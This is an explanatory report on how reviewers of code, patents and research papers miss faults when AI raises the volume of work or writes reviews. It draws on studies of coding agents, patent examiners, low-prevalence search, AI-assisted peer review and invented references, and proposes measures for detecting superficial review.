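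Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed this reliance in a laboratory. They had 36 people complete six small programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the tests didn't catch. Although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality, participants missed the fault in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants worked on one task at a time and moved on when they were satisfied, so people may start approving code because it passed the tests well before they are overloaded.

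### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines overload at a software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 code changes. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. They reached the target ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and the additional changes were larger.

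The overload led to delays and to signs that some reviews were a formality. Changes took longer to go from first edit to merge, though perhaps partly because larger changes take longer to write. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews with comments stayed about the same. This could mean that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the additional changes without reading them carefully, but they may also have read good changes carefully and had nothing to say.

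Developers did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of changes afterwards. AI reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. The code may also have improved, or some faults may not have surfaced yet. He et al. describe the company as an unusually favourable place to introduce AI, so other companies may fare worse.

In open-source software, the share of changes that people review varies widely with the sample. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 23%, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged changes that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment, but only 1.3% of changes by AI alone closed without any. Neither paper's figures relate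 review to workload, so they don't show that overload caused the lack of review.

Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce human reviewers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per change and 10% more changes. Contributors also submitted many more changes in the first month, apparently because they welcomed the tool.

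### Patent examiners with less time

The software records don't show whether hurried approvals were wrong. The best evidence on that comes from patents. An American examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotted time by 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The office assigns applications within a field mostly at random, and some pay rises leave the allotted time unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from the effect of experience.

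Patent examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also issued fewer rejections for obviousness, rejections that take especially long because they often require piecing together several earlier documents. When an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, from a starting rate that the published percentages imply was about 67%. The additional patents also seem to have been weaker. Their inventors less often obtained patents in Europe and Japan, where the requirements are similar and the offices spend more on each application.

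Lack of time led to approvals because American patent law presumes that an application qualifies. An examiner has to grant the patent unless they can state a reason for rejecting it, and a grant needs almost no justification. Where rejection is easier, overload should cause wrong rejections instead. For example, a journal editor can reject a paper after glancing at the abstract but needs reviewers' reports to accept it.

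These results are evidence against a sharp threshold, at least in this range. Examiners became more lenient while they still had many hours for each application, which was enough time to read it. An institution can therefore lose accuracy gradually, even if review never becomes a mere formality.

### Faults that seldom appear

Reviewers can also become less effective when the work they check gets better, because errors become rarer. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people often miss things that seldom appear. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted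 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people can still recognise them but demand more evidence before reporting one. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. It was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing there. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true effect may be weaker than the published average.

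If AI producers improve, faults will become rare for their reviewers too, and a rising miss rate could cancel much of the improvement. The effect should be weaker than in image searches, because looking for a knife in a picture differs from following an argument, and code reviewers seldom learn at once whether they were right. Still, the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Planting known faults might keep reviewers alert for longer, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people read each image.

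### Peer review by 28,000 people

A conference has to decide on its papers by a fixed date, so it can't handle overload by letting papers wait. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The organisers tripled the committee to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell from roughly 1.6 to about one. But organisers who need that many people have to accept less experienced ones, and the ratio doesn't measure how carefully members read the papers.

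Journals have more freedom to turn papers away early. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* summarises a study by the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews. Submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while their writing quality has fallen. The journal rejects most of the additional papers, many before they reach a reviewer. Yet more than 30% of the reviews show some AI use, as estimated with the detector Pangram. Those reviews are harder to read and focus more on theory and less on data.

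The number of reviews at ICLR, the machine learning conference, had roughly kept up with submissions, but humans may not have written all of the added reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of the 2026 reviews in full and contributed to more than half of them. ICLR's rules (ICLR, 2025) let reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result, but having it write the whole review may breach the conference's code of ethics.

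Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. The company ran it on reviews from 2022 and it labelled none as wholly AI-written. False positives therefore probably explain little of the 21%, although people's writing style may have changed since then. Some reviewers could have read the paper closely and used AI only to write up their conclusions. But reviews with more AI-written text gave higher scores, which Emi takes as a sign that reviewers had let AI judge the papers too. These reviews were also longer, so a conference can't use length to tell whether a reviewer read the paper.

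A reviewer who leaves the verdict to a chatbot may well accept the paper. Verma gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The models had the conference's reviewing guidelines but no target acceptance rate. Newer models, or instructions to be strict, might give different results.

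### What AAAI's trial of AI reviews measured

AAAI also tried out AI reviews openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. It examined each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the significance of the results. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before revising it. All the reviews were done in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 per paper. They contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

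Most of the trial's evidence is opinion. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead for identifying technical errors. They also found that the AI reviews made too much of minor issues and more often contained technical errors of their own. Committee members gave these answers about the AI reviews:

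| | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a person would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

If these impressions are right, people and the AI system each catch some things the other misses. But only about 1,400 of these responses came from the committee, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

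Biswas and colleagues also measured recall directly on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It did best on technical correctness, at 76%, and worst on the significance of the work, at 45%.

The survey and the recall test don't show whether the conference accepted better papers or whether reviewers saved time. The AI reviews were added to the human ones, so the committee had more to read, and respondents complained about the length of the AI reviews. A conference could test whether AI can reduce the load by replacing one human review with an AI review on a random half of its papers and having independent experts compare the decisions.

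### Invented references that nobody looked up

Checking a paper's references takes almost no judgement, because each one either matches a real publication or doesn't. Language models often invent plausible references. For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built a program that looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. They counted a reference as probably invented only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. In 2025, about one in twenty papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented.

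Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 invented references in 53 NeurIPS papers, all of which had got past three to five expert reviewers. In biomedicine, the share of papers containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

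An invented reference in a reviewed paper shows that a paper can pass review without anyone checking that the works it cites exist, which is one of the simplest checks. It doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, since they may have studied the experiments closely and skipped the bibliography.

Cost doesn't explain this, since one of the scans by Russinovich and colleagues cost about 4 cents per paper, or roughly $920 for all 22,977 AAAI papers. But a person who spends a minute on each of 50 references needs 50 minutes, and each reviewer can assume that another has checked them. The conference could run the program instead, but somebody would have to confirm its findings, because some flags may be wrong. The system in the biomedical study had 91% precision, so about one flag in eleven was wrong. If the program flagged one AAAI paper in twenty and each took half an hour to settle, the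 conference would need about 575 hours.

The organisers would also have to decide what to do about the papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a dispute over whether conferences should reject or retract them or let the authors correct them. Organisers who expect such a dispute have some reason not to look for these papers.

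Anonymity rules can also delay automated checks. In 2026 ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, ran an automated system on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. After people confirmed the invented references it flagged, the organisers rejected more than 100 papers. Reviewers had already found many other invented references by hand during the review. If the automated check had come first, they could have spent that time on other papers.

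### Warning signs an institution can measure

Asking reviewers how they are coping won't reliably reveal nominal review. In the programming experiment, participants were almost as confident when they had missed a fault as when they had caught it. An institution can instead track the time spent on each item, the approval rate at different loads, and how many approvals later turn out to be wrong. With invented figures, an agency's records might look like this:

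| | Quiet month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|
| Items decided | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average wait for a decision | 5 days | 5 days |
| Average reviewing time per item | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share approved | 67% | 78% |
| Approvals that were wrong | 4% | 11% |

The number of wrong approvals rose from 27 to 172, but an agency that reported only decisions and waiting times would seem to have doubled its output with no downside.

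Time per item is the easiest of these to record. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the fault. A lower average can also mean that reviewers have better tools, and the recorded time is too high when a reviewer leaves the window open during a break. A more informative measure is the number of approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the item. At 400 lines an hour, a 1,200-line change takes three hours to read, so a reviewer who approves it after five minutes can't have read it all.

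The approval rate is harder to interpret, because a surge may bring better or worse submissions than usual. The institution can control for this by assigning items at random and comparing reviewers with full queues to reviewers with light ones in the same week. If the true approval rates were 80% and 70%, about 290 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A falling approval rate is the warning sign where rejecting is easier than approving, as at many journals.

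Reversals of approvals come closest to measuring mistakes, but they arrive late and depend on somebody looking for faults. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the steady rate of reversals is reassuring only if people searched as hard as before. Institutions should also count each reversal in the month of the original approval, or a rise in errors will seem to start long after the overload did.

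A second review of a random sample gives a faster answer. The European and Japanese patent offices in effect provided a second review by examining the same inventions with more resources. The agency in the table could ask rested reviewers to re-examine about 220 approvals from each month, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 4% to 11%. Each month's sample would take about 147 hours at 40 minutes per approval, or more than a fifth of its reviewers' time that month.
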